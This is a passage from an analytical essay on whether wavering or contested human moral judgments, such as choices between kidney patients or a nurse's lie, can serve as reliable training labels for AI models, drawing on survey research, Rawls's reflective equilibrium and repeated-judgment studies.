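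Asking the same people a second time does help. The table adds a population between the two extremes, in which two-thirds of people say yes 80% of the time and one-third say no 80% of the time, so the overall share of yes answers is also 60%. The figures assume that each person's leaning is the only link between their two answers.

| Population | Yes twice | No twice | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
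| Everyone firm | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Everyone leaning, 80% consistent | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| Everyone wavering | 36% | 16% | 48% |

Write Pᵢ for the probability that person i says yes, and p for its average over the population. The variance of a single answer then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of Pᵢ between people + average of Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

The left side is 0.24 in all three populations. With firm people, the first part is 0.24 and the second is 0. With leaning people, the first is 0.08 and the second is 0.16. With wavering people, the first is 0 and the second is 0.24. The second part is half the reversal rate, so repeated answers, such as those in the kidney studies, are enough to estimate it.

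It takes few repeats to tell firm people from wavering people, since ten wavering people would all repeat their first answers only about once in 700 tries. Telling wavering people from leaning people takes more repeats, because on average 4.8 of ten wavering people would reverse their answers, compared with 3.2 of ten leaning people.

A 60% target works for all three populations if the developer only wants to forecast survey results, because a new sample would show about 60% again. A perspectivist could defend the target on that ground, but the case for preserving the split was that a majority vote silences people with different values. The wavering population has no such minority, because a different four people may say no next week.

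### Attempts to separate signal from noise

Developers who have only one answer per person on each case can still look for patterns across cases. If a rater's other answers predict which side they will take in the nurse case, that rater's differences from other people are at least partly stable. The methods below all use some version of this idea, and each needs an assumption to make up for the lack of repeated answers to the same case.

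*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group of raters has one true answer to each case. A rater either gives that answer or, with a probability that varies by rater, picks a label without regard to the case. The paper calls this second behaviour spam, though it applies the word to any deviation from the group's answer. The algorithm estimates the groups' answers and the raters' reliability together.

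They tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, of whom 20% belonged to a minority, and 500 cases with five labels each. As they increased the share of cases on which the two groups truly differed, older methods recovered the minority's answers less often, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its estimates of raters' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for the closest older method. In a second simulation, five labels per case gave 92% accuracy for a minority of 30%, but a minority of 10% would have needed more than 15.

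The simulated raters behaved as the method assumes, and results on real data were mixed. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closer to each group's actual distribution of politeness ratings, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the choice of method made no significant difference on offensiveness ratings. Moral cases could easily resemble the offensiveness task. If three of five older raters and three of five younger ones say yes to the nurse case, the method will tend to infer "permissible" for both groups and treat the four no answers as spam, even if those four people hold their view firmly.

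For the earlier *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and write a reason for each label. The annotators later reviewed the pooled labels and reasons, including their own, and marked which ones made sense. If an annotator rejected their own label, the researchers counted it as an error. Some of the variation was error, but much of it remained after this check. The average item still had 1.50 different labels, or 1.28 when the researchers relied on the other annotators' verdicts.

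A rater can accept an old reason without being willing to give the same answer again. One who wavers about the nurse could accept both "permissible, because it spared them pain" and "impermissible, because it was a lie". The check would pass both labels without showing that the rater had no settled view.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data with a more general model. In it, a label depends on five things: the interpretation of the case that everyone shares, a stable difference in how the annotator interprets that case, the case's difficulty, the annotator's general habits, and passing influences such as tiredness. Perspectivists want to keep the stable difference. It accounts for the 60/40 split if annotators' judgments are firm and is zero if they waver.

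When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied mostly by item (a standard deviation of 0.74 between items and 0.30 between annotators). When they counted only labels that annotators themselves later rejected, errors varied almost entirely by annotator (1.19 between annotators and 0.05 between items). Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but lower odds of being rejected later by the annotators who gave them. Annotators apparently stood by their own readings of ambiguous sentences even when others read them differently. Chew and colleagues conclude that a model of several individual truths fits the task better than a model of one shared truth.

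That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. There were only four annotators, and the large differences between them may come from how strictly each one judged explanations. The best sign of distinct interpretations is that some annotators accepted particular colleagues' labels unusually often. This pattern accounts for roughly 4% of the total variance on the model's underlying scale (0.23 out of about 5.6, including chance). Part of that 4% could come from annotators' verdicts on their own labels, which are included in the sixteen pairings. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that shared shortcuts or shared training could produce the same pattern even if there aren't several truths. Their analysis of cases where annotators rejected their own labels also can't separate a change of interpretation from tiredness or distraction, and they recommend collecting repeated judgments.

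Further work on the same kind of data suggests the variation isn't random. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that the four annotators had different habits, with one choosing "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), annotators who gave the same type of reason were very likely to give the same label. But whether one sentence follows from another is a question about language, and people may answer it more consistently than they answer whether a nurse may lie to a grieving family.

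### Whether language models can predict the split

A language model that accurately predicted human disagreement would save a developer a lot of relabelling. The developer could use its predictions to find the cases that need more raters, but not as an anchor, because an anchor has to be independent of the model.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using 60 set-ups that covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They distinguished predicting disagreement from ordinary calibration. If 60% of raters choose a label, a model that is certain of that label is perfectly calibrated against the majority label but fails to predict that 40% of raters chose differently.

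On the most divided cases, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse than comparable models trained on human feedback, winning only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of outputs and found that those from the reasoning models usually focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them in the same way. Outputs from the models trained on human feedback focused more on differences between people, and these models did better when they reasoned step by step.

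None of the language models did well on these cases, though. Ni and colleagues chose cases where the minority made up at least a third of the raters, so a constant guess of 50% would have been off by at most 17 points. The language models' errors, averaged over model sizes, ranged from 19 to 29 points. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody had told the models that the cases were divided. Small models trained on thousands of human labels did better on most of the tasks. On divided chatbot preferences, one small model was off by 9 points, while the best language model was off by 18. On hate speech, the small model was off by 25 points and the best language model by 17.

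The largest model in those tests, DeepSeek-R1, is now far behind the best, but newer models have had similar trouble. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive different age groups would find a set of comments. When the model had only the task description, its confidence intervals contained the group's actual average 11.7% of the time. Telling it to answer as a member of the group raised this only to 13.3%, and giving it a few labelled examples raised it to 53.3%. Correcting its estimates with a small sample of human ratings raised it to 95%. On politeness, the model's own estimates were nearly as accurate as the corrected ones.

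Predicting individual raters' answers is also hard. On the irony task in the LeWiDi competition, the winning system got 28.9% of raters' answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that guess. The raters may have had few stable habits, or the systems may have missed them, and the competition data can't show which. Including a rater's past answers improved the winning system's predictions a lot, while demographic information barely helped. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well such systems would predict the answers of the newly recruited raters that a fresh check requires.

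Less evidence exists on moral questions, but it suggests the same conclusion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models matched human judgments when people largely agreed but failed to capture the range of judgments when people were divided. They also drew on a narrower set of values than people did. Prompting the models to consider more values substantially reduced the gap.

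Language models seem better at finding contested cases than at predicting how human judgments split on them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that agreement, averaged over 13 models, dropped from about 0.89 to 0.66 on texts that divide human coders. Most of the models were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on those texts. A developer could use that sensitivity as an inexpensive way to choose which cases to send to human raters.

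### What people say and what is right

Even a perfectly estimated distribution records only what people say. If 60% of people think the nurse acted permissibly, it doesn't follow that the nurse did. A large survey in a slave-owning society would also have produced precise proportions, and a model corrected towards them would have accurately learned that society's opinions, including its approval of slavery.

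The distribution also doesn't determine what the model should do. If there is one kidney and people split 60/40 in favor of Patient A, following the majority discards the minority's judgment again, and giving Patient A the kidney 60% of the time leaves the decision to chance. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that even a model that has learned many opinions usually has to produce one output, and that researchers have few ways to judge that output other than comparing it with the majority label.

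Perspectivists can answer that a majority label has the same weakness, since it also records only what people say, and that it hides how many of them disagreed. According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, strong perspectivism accepts that factual questions have true answers but holds that on evaluative questions the thing to measure is the distribution of judgments. Fleisig and colleagues add that reasonable people who fully understand a question can still disagree, in which case there may be no single correct label.

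A perspectivist also doesn't have to count every answer equally. Fleisig and colleagues criticise simple averages because people differ in how much they know about a case and how much the decision affects them. A developer could therefore give patients on the waiting list more say over kidney allocation. But someone has to choose those weights, and that choice is a moral judgment that can't be derived from the label distribution.

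The reply is most convincing when the 40% who disagree have reasons they would stand by. If many of them would say yes when asked again, the developer is preserving answers the raters would not repeat.

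## The view that unsettled judgments cannot serve as an anchor

Averaging a rater's answers and learning the spread of a group's answers both assume that raters already have a judgment to report. Many raters may have no view about the nurse until someone asks, and their answer may then depend on how the question was asked.

### Answers without attitudes

The classic evidence comes from Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. People's first answers predicted their third answers about as well as their second answers did. If opinions had been gradually changing, the second answers should have predicted the third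 better.

Converse proposed a "black and white" model in which some people hold a fixed view and everyone else answers at random. Researchers now call the random answers non-attitudes. The model fitted a question about government and private business almost perfectly, but it fitted other questions less well. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real view on the business question.

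If a share h of people hold firm views and the rest toss a coin, the share who give matching answers in two interviews is h + (1 − h)/2. A match rate of 65% then implies that only 30% of people have a view. The same rate also fits the noise view, in which everyone has a view but misreports it about 23% of the time. On a question that splits people evenly, it takes a fourth interview to separate these explanations, because both predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer in the first three.

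| Answers over four interviews | 30% firm, 70% guessing | Everyone has a view, 23% error |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer four times | 39% | 36% |
| Three of one, one of the other | 35% | 46% |
| Two of each | 26% | 18% |

Telling the two apart reliably would take around 200 raters, each judging the same case four times.

Guessers are also hard to screen out, since half of them repeat their answer by luck on a single retest. If 30% of raters have a view, only 46% of those who give the same answer twice actually have a view. Among those who give the same answer four times, the share is 77%.

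Converse had another reason to attribute unstable answers to the respondents rather than the questions. People who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it, so the questions seemed to work for people who cared about the topic. A developer might therefore learn more from raters who have already thought about transplants than from asking other raters again, although the first group may not represent the public. Converse also found that answers were steadier on familiar subjects, such as jobs and race, than on remote ones, such as foreign aid. Kidney allocation is remote for most people, but lying to a grieving family is less remote, so non-attitudes may be rarer on that subject.

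### Judgments built from the question

People can also answer sincerely and carefully without having had a view beforehand. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments and concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. In one experiment, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Of those who chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Others saw the programmes with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. The researchers inferred from those figures that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives.

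Slovic argues that people who choose between options rely on the most important feature, which is easy to justify, while people who fill in a number have to trade one feature against another. If kidney raters behave similarly, a developer will learn different weights by asking them to choose between patients than by asking how many years of waiting would offset ten years of life. Repeating either question wouldn't reveal the problem, because the answers to each could be stable.

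Economists tried to eliminate similar reversals in choices between gambles by using real money and raising the stakes, but the reversals disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Raters who judge the nurse have no such market to correct their reversals.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explain how someone can give opposite answers and mean both. They call a reason for taking one side of an issue a consideration. Their theory has three axioms:

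- Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
- Chance affects which considerations come to mind, and recent thoughts have an advantage.
- People answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind.

In one study, a teacher emphatically favoured more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. When the interviewers asked people for their thoughts on an issue before recording their answers, about three-quarters showed some conflict.

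Suppose a rater has ten considerations about the nurse, six for and four against, all equally likely to come to mind. The rater says yes 60% of the time after thinking of only one, 67% after three, 74% after five, and always after all ten. This rater has a leaning that more thought would bring out, as the noise view predicts.

But suppose the words "spare the family" make each favourable consideration twice as likely to come to mind as each unfavourable one. A rater who thinks of only one consideration will then say yes 75% of the time. If the question instead uses the word "lie", and this makes each unfavourable consideration twice as likely to come to mind as each favourable one, the figure is 43%. Since there is no reason to think that any wording leaves all ten equally likely, a survey can't be relied on to recover the 60%.

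Zaller and Feldman take a position between Converse and the noise view. They object that "measurement error" often makes up half or more of the variation in answers, which makes the term little more than a name for what researchers can't explain. They also reject Converse's claim that unstable answers are mostly guesses. They read a president's 55% approval as a balance of considerations, even though a different 55% may approve next time. On that reading, a developer can learn something about the public from 60% support for the nurse.

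Unsettled human judgments are a poor anchor for a model that can change them. Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) emphasises how much political elites influence public opinion by framing issues. A language model that writes the case descriptions, or explains its verdict before raters answer, has similar influence. If a rater has no prior view, the details that the model puts first may largely determine the judgment. A rater with a settled view should be harder to steer.

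### Four kinds of response

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to give responses that people prefer. It argues that developers should ask whether raters' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. It distinguishes four kinds of answer and prescribes how to treat each.

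| Response | What lies behind it | Information about values | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | None | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | Weak | Improve the way of asking and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as a confused rater | None | Fix the task or screen the raters |
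| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not fully formed | Strongest | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

Ghafouri and colleagues would check whether a rater answers consistently at different times, under equivalent wordings, in different orders and across cases that involve the same value. A changed answer to an identical question suggests a non-attitude, while a change with the wording suggests a constructed preference. Raters who interpret a question differently from each other will still pass all these checks if each keeps to one interpretation. One may take "should get the kidney" to mean that the patient would benefit most, and another that the patient has waited longest. They would seem to have different values, even though they may only have understood the question differently.

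The distinction between non-attitudes and constructed preferences matters a lot for moral cases, because only non-attitudes call for exclusion. Ghafouri and colleagues draw this line according to what is being rated. They count wildly different ratings of a routine greeting as non-attitudes, because a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. They count different ratings of a reply to a controversial question as constructed preferences, because there are several legitimate ways to judge the reply. Nearly every contested moral case has real considerations on both sides, so this test would class almost all wavering about the nurse as constructed and exclude almost none of it. That seems too generous, because a rater can tick "permissible" without having thought about the family or the lie, and we can't tell from the content of the case whether they did.

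Ghafouri and colleagues agree with the noise view that when a rater prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, this can be a weak preference worth training on. But they object that random utility models don't distinguish this rater from one who has no preference or one whose answers depend on the wording. Errors also may not cancel out, since the less consistent raters in one of their datasets judged prompts to be less harmful. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting answers to address these problems produces a better model.

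### The argument from framing

Someone may have a real attitude about the nurse and still be an unreliable judge of what the nurse should have done. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that moral intuitions, by which he means moral beliefs that people don't infer from other beliefs, are too sensitive to presentation to stand on their own. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

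1. If circumstances make a moral intuition unreliable, and we ought to know this, the intuition needs support from other beliefs before we are justified in holding it.
2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where framing affects them.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances, our moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

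*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), which Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote, explains the second step. If people call an act right under one description and wrong under another, and the descriptions don't differ in any morally relevant way, at least one of the judgments is mistaken. We can know this without knowing which one. The difficulty is showing that the descriptions are morally equivalent. A defender of the nurse could deny that "spare the family" and "lie to the family" are.

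Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but thinks the second is too quick. Eyesight is fallible too, and people are still justified in believing most of what they see. To show that moral intuitions are unreliable, Sinnott-Armstrong would need evidence that framing has a high enough chance of determining what people believe. Demaree-Cotton estimates this chance by comparing groups who saw different versions. In one experiment, people read about a seller who lied about a car's defects to a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% judged it worse to deceive the friend than the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. From this difference, Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's answer.

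McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups isn't the same as the chance that framing decides an individual's judgment. The 22 points are a net change, so if some people's answers moved in the opposite direction, as many as 46% could have answered differently in the other order. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), likewise argue that researchers can't accurately estimate the extent of framing effects from comparisons between groups alone.

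Neither side's average is much of a guide to the cases that active selection picks. In the choice model, a wording that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "yes" raises the chance of that answer from 50% to 62% in a close case, but only from 97% to 98% in a clear one. Demaree-Cotton could therefore be right about moral intuitions in general while Sinnott-Armstrong is right about intuitions on most of the cases that an algorithm sends to raters. McDonald and colleagues add that how much unreliability is acceptable depends on the stakes, which in kidney allocation may include someone's life.

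Under this argument, unreliable intuitions can still have value, but they need support. For a developer, that support could be people giving the same answer when a case is worded in several ways, or a principle that people accept on other grounds. A label on a close case with neither kind of support shouldn't overrule a model.

### Rawls's filter

The philosopher John Rawls looked for principles of that kind, and began by setting aside the sort of judgment that active selection collects. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he proposed testing moral principles against "considered judgments" made by reasonable and well-informed people. The judge must have nothing to gain from the verdict, must have looked carefully into the facts and must feel certain. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the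 same way, which rules out both disagreement and instability. Rawls also wanted cases that were not especially difficult.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls again discards judgments that people make hesitantly or with little confidence, along with those they make when they are upset, frightened or likely to benefit, because such judgments are likely to be mistaken. People then look for principles that fit the remaining judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they keep adjusting both until they all fit together. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium.

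Active selection conflicts with Rawls's filter. A rater with a 50% chance of saying yes gives the same answer three times running only 25% of the time, compared with 86% for a rater with a 95% chance. A developer who used uncertainty sampling and then kept only stable judgments would pay for many labels and discard most of them. Active selection is meant to find the answers that would teach the model most, while Rawls's filter is meant to find the answers most likely to be right. One answer can serve both purposes when an expert can reliably label a hard image, but nobody can look up the right answer to a question such as who should get a kidney.

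### Anchoring on settled cases

*A Theory of Justice* suggests starting from confident judgments instead. Rawls observes that people are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but much less sure how a society should distribute wealth and authority. He hoped that principles which fit the confident judgments would guide people where they are in doubt.

A developer could do something similar for kidney allocation. Let L be the weight on each year of life gained and W the weight on each year of waiting, and suppose the patients differ in nothing else. If raters steadily favour a patient who would gain 20 more years than the other but has waited 2 years less, then 20L > 2W, so W is less than 10L. If they also steadily favour a patient who has waited 10 years longer but would gain 1 year less, then 10W > L, so W is more than 0.1L.

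These two judgments determine the answer for some pairs nobody has seen. If Patient A has waited 1 year longer and Patient B would gain 15 more years, B has the stronger claim for every value of W in the range. If A has waited 4 years longer and B would gain 10 more years, A has the stronger claim only if W is above 2.5L, and the settled cases don't determine whether it is. The model could then report that the case is open. Someone would still have to allocate the kidney, perhaps by lottery, but the model wouldn't present the result as a moral judgment people had endorsed.

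A range from 0.1L to 10L leaves many cases open, but the developer can narrow it by asking about closer and closer cases until raters start to waver. If their steady answers show that W lies between 1.5L and 3L, the upper limit is only twice the lower one instead of a hundred times. The wavering shows roughly where the open range begins, even if no single answer within that range shows who should get the kidney.

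Rival principles can differ in more than their weights. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong and someone who thinks it is wrong unless it prevents greater suffering will agree about a swindler who lies for money but disagree about the nurse. If the developer discards the nurse case because people waver on it, the remaining cases may not show which principle the model should follow. Rawls's 1951 paper also uses divisive cases to test principles. One of its tests is whether a principle can settle such cases in a way that competent judges find acceptable after discussion. People would still judge the nurse under this test, but they would consider a proposed principle and the arguments for it when they did.

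Confident judgments can also be prejudiced. Suppose 85% of people in a slave-owning society firmly accept slavery, 5% firmly reject it and 10% waver. If a developer discards the waverers, support for slavery among the rest rises to 94%. People who are giving up a prejudice may well hesitate before they reject it, so a filter for confidence can remove early signs that a moral view is changing. Rawls's other conditions help a little, since they would exclude slave owners, who stand to gain from their answers. They help less with a prejudice that nearly everyone shares and few gain from, such as a confident belief that a disabled patient has a weaker claim to a kidney.

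Reflective equilibrium allows people to correct even a settled judgment when it conflicts with a principle that has enough support. But if a model makes these revisions itself, it could reach coherence by dropping the judgments that were meant to constrain it. For settled cases to work as an anchor, people rather than the model have to decide when to give one up.

### Cases with no single right answer

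Raters who waver aren't necessarily at fault. Some moral questions may be vague, just as it is vague who counts as tall. A stranger who could save a child's life for £1 ought to pay, but perhaps they needn't if it would cost them everything they own. There may be no exact amount at which the duty ends. For amounts in the middle, it may be neither definitely true nor definitely false that the stranger ought to pay, and hesitation would then be fitting. Some philosophers instead hold that vague terms have exact boundaries that nobody can know. If they are right, hesitation is still reasonable, but it reflects ignorance.

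Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good, and calls such options "on a par". Chang supports this by considering a small improvement to one option. Suppose that neither of two kidney patients seems to have the stronger claim. If their claims were exactly equal, adding one month to Patient A's expected gain would make A's claim stronger. Yet many people would still think neither claim was stronger, which suggests that the original claims weren't equal.

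A sceptic can reply that the extra month does settle which patient has the stronger claim and people fail to notice. Chang answers with examples where people seem to know everything relevant, such as whether a cup of coffee or a cup of tea tastes better to them. That answer is weaker in the kidney case, because raters have no comparable authority over which patient has the stronger claim. John Broome's *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) offers another explanation, that it is indeterminate which option is better. "A has the stronger claim" would then be neither true nor false, whereas it is false if the patients are on a par.

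A developer could look for signs of either possibility by gradually improving one patient's claim. Suppose a rater is evenly split, and each extra year of life for Patient A adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing A. The choice model predicts that the rater will choose A 62% of the time after one extra year, 73% after two and 82% after three. If the patients are on a par, the rater might still choose A about 50% of the time at each of these steps, and shift sharply towards A only after a larger improvement. Such a plateau would count against the smooth formula, but it wouldn't distinguish parity from vagueness, and a rater who ignores small differences to save effort could also produce it.

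If a case has no single right answer, raters would need an option besides "Patient A" and "Patient B", such as "neither patient has the stronger claim", because neither patient would be a correct label. A soft label of 50% wouldn't be enough, since a firmly divided population would produce the same label. Adding the option could change the results a lot. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which a "don't know" option dramatically shifted the distribution of answers. Some raters would choose the new option to avoid thinking about the case, so the developer would also need to check whether raters who choose it waver when they have to pick a patient.

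## How often people reverse their own moral judgments

A developer can average out a rater's reversals if they are rare, but not if the rater's answers to a case are nearly random. Researchers who asked the same people the same moral question several times have found both kinds of rater, and many in between. They have also found that reversals are much more common on contested cases, although the researchers picked those cases by hand.

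### The same two patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies in which people judged 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two, so someone who finished Study Two judged each of them 20 times. The researchers intended three of the six pairs to divide people and three to be easy. They shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make repeats harder to recognise. They analysed only participants who gave at least half of the 600 requested answers, which left 19 of 30 people in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two.

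They measure response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match that person's more frequent answer. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and nobody can score below 50%. In Study Two, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the three easy pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the three contested ones. In Study One, two of the pairs meant to be contested drew wide agreement, with 92% of answers favouring the same patient, and stability on them was 94% and 95%. Stability was 90% on the one pair that did divide people, 59% to 41%.

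Most participants who changed their answers still leaned toward one patient, and the strength of that leaning varied from person to person, as random utility models predict. Two other models could also produce the 86% average, but they don't fit the individual answers. In the noise view's simplest model, everyone slips 14% of the time. About 3 of 52 participants would then have given the same answer 20 times running, or about 12 if each had answered only ten times, but between 15 and 23 never changed their answer to a given contested pair. In Converse's black-and-white model, the average would come from a mixture of firm views and random answers. But on each contested pair, between 20 and 25 participants changed their answer at least once while still choosing the same patient at least 80% of the time. Someone answering at random would favor one patient that strongly only about 1% of the time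 over 20 answers, or 11% over ten. (The published counts add up to 55 participants rather than 52, but the discrepancy is too small to affect either comparison.)

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain many of the reversals. On the contested pairs, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 or 7 for contested answers overall, whereas answers reversed through skimming should have been quicker. The comparison pools all participants, so some of the gap may come from people who are both slower and more likely to reverse themselves. Participants in Study Two also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so misclicks were probably rare.

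The amount of information also had little effect on stability. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed on all five features, as in the contested pairs, and stability was still 99.0%. The best predictor of reversals was how close the two patients' scores were under the participant's own weights, which would also explain the longer response times.

### How much of a split is wavering

Repeated answers also show how much of the variance on a case comes from lasting differences between people and how much from wavering. Boerstler and colleagues don't report this split, but their published figures are enough to calculate it. In the contested pair they label S2C1, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and Patient B 20, but B has waited two years longer and could work 20 more hours a week. Participants chose A in 63.2% of their answers, so the total variance is

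0.632 × 0.368 ≈ 0.233

A person with stability S contributes S(1 − S) to the within-person part. The average of that over all participants depends only on the mean and standard deviation of stability, which were 85.8% and 14.1 points:

within-person variance = 0.858 × (1 − 0.858) − 0.141² ≈ 0.102

About 44% of the variance therefore comes from people changing their own answers, and 56% from lasting differences between people. The table gives the same calculation for the other contested pairs and for one easy pair.

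| Pair | Answers for A | Mean stability (SD) | Total variance | Within-person variance | Within-person share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C1, contested | 63.2% | 85.8% (14.1) | 0.233 | 0.102 | 44% |
| S2C2, contested | 52.9% | 86.4% (14.4) | 0.249 | 0.097 | 39% |
| S2C3, contested | 71.9% | 87.9% (14.5) | 0.202 | 0.085 | 42% |
| S2U1, easy | 99.2% | 99.0% (3.8) | 0.008 | 0.008 | nearly all |

These shares are slightly too low, because a limited number of answers tends to make a person look steadier than they are. The corrected share for S2C1 is 46% if everyone answered 20 times and 49% if everyone answered 10 times.

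The implied chance that two answers from the same person differ is 17% to 20% on the contested pairs and about 2% on the easy one, which puts the contested pairs between the firm and leaning populations in the earlier nurse example. More than half of the spread on the contested pairs comes from differences between people, which perspectivists are right to want to preserve. But using a soft label of 63% treats all of the spread as disagreement between people, although nearly half comes from individuals changing their own answers.

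### A larger study of reversals

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar experiment with many more people. They described each patient by eight features, including past crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. They held up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and showed six pairs of patients twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

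On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often on the two pairs in which nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and more often where the features conflicted.

Like Boerstler and colleagues, Keswani and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty by the gap between the two patients' scores under the participant's own weights. Each additional log-odds unit of gap was associated with about 4 points more stability. They estimated the weights from pairs that they did not repeat, which avoids the circularity in Boerstler and colleagues' study. However, someone who answers erratically throughout gets small weights, which make every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling everyone's weights to the same length. Both studies found that judgments were more stable when the gap was larger,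 and neither has the other's flaw, so the link is probably real.

Keswani and colleagues take such links as a sign that instability is more than random noise. But the link with difficulty doesn't show this, because the choice model predicts the same link from random noise alone.

They also looked for changes in the weights. They fitted a separate model to each session's answers and measured how much more often a participant's models agreed with one another than expected by chance. They then split participants at the median on both measures.

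| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of each session | Participants | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed the most features, with weights that moved around |

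Three-quarters of participants were either stable on both measures or unstable on both. This is partly expected, since erratic answers make the fitted models erratic too. For the group that was unstable on both, Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the shift in weights. But they measured the shift as a running total of the changes between sessions, so it could only rise, and some of it would come from fitting eight weights to 60 noisy answers.

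### Learning, fatigue or noise

The unstable participants' answers were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on 80% of each participant's answers and tested them on the rest. One type of network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's combined answers, but this model made more errors in every group than the networks trained on individual participants.

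Inconsistent answers can raise a model's error rate even when it has estimated a person's preferences correctly. If a rater chooses Patient A 80% of the time, a model with exactly that estimate will still be wrong about one answer in five. That kind of error should stay constant over time. But for people who were unstable on both measures, networks trained on three of the first four sessions did significantly worse as more time passed, which suggests that these people's choices were really changing. The error rate rose by only a few percentage points.

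Even a lasting change may not be an improvement. Suppose a rater begins by weighing years gained, dependents and waiting time, but by the fifth session considers only years gained. Many of the steadier participants simplified their choices in roughly this way. The rater may have realized that only years gained matter, in which case a developer should use the latest answers. Or the rater may be tired and taking a shortcut, in which case the earliest answers are better. The choices would be the same either way, so a developer cannot determine the reason from the choices alone.

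The same difficulty arises with people who keep wavering. They may not have formed a preference yet, in which case Keswani and colleagues suggest that a developer show them more cases and wait. Or they may be thinking hard about each pair because the stakes are high, in which case the developer could use their current answers and point out the inconsistencies.

It is hard to tell a lasting change of mind from wavering when a person has judged the same pair only a few times. A participant who completed three sessions judged each repeated pair six times. Someone who chose by coin toss would have a 16% chance of switching exactly once in six judgments, as in A, A, A, B, B, B, which looks like a lasting change. With ten judgments, the chance falls to 2%.

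Stable answers may not be carefully considered. After the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings matched their choices least closely among people with stable answers, who said that more features mattered than they appeared to use. This result was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared rankings of the features instead. Still, a developer who keeps only the most consistent raters may keep some who have stopped reading most of the description.

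### Life-and-death dilemmas a week apart

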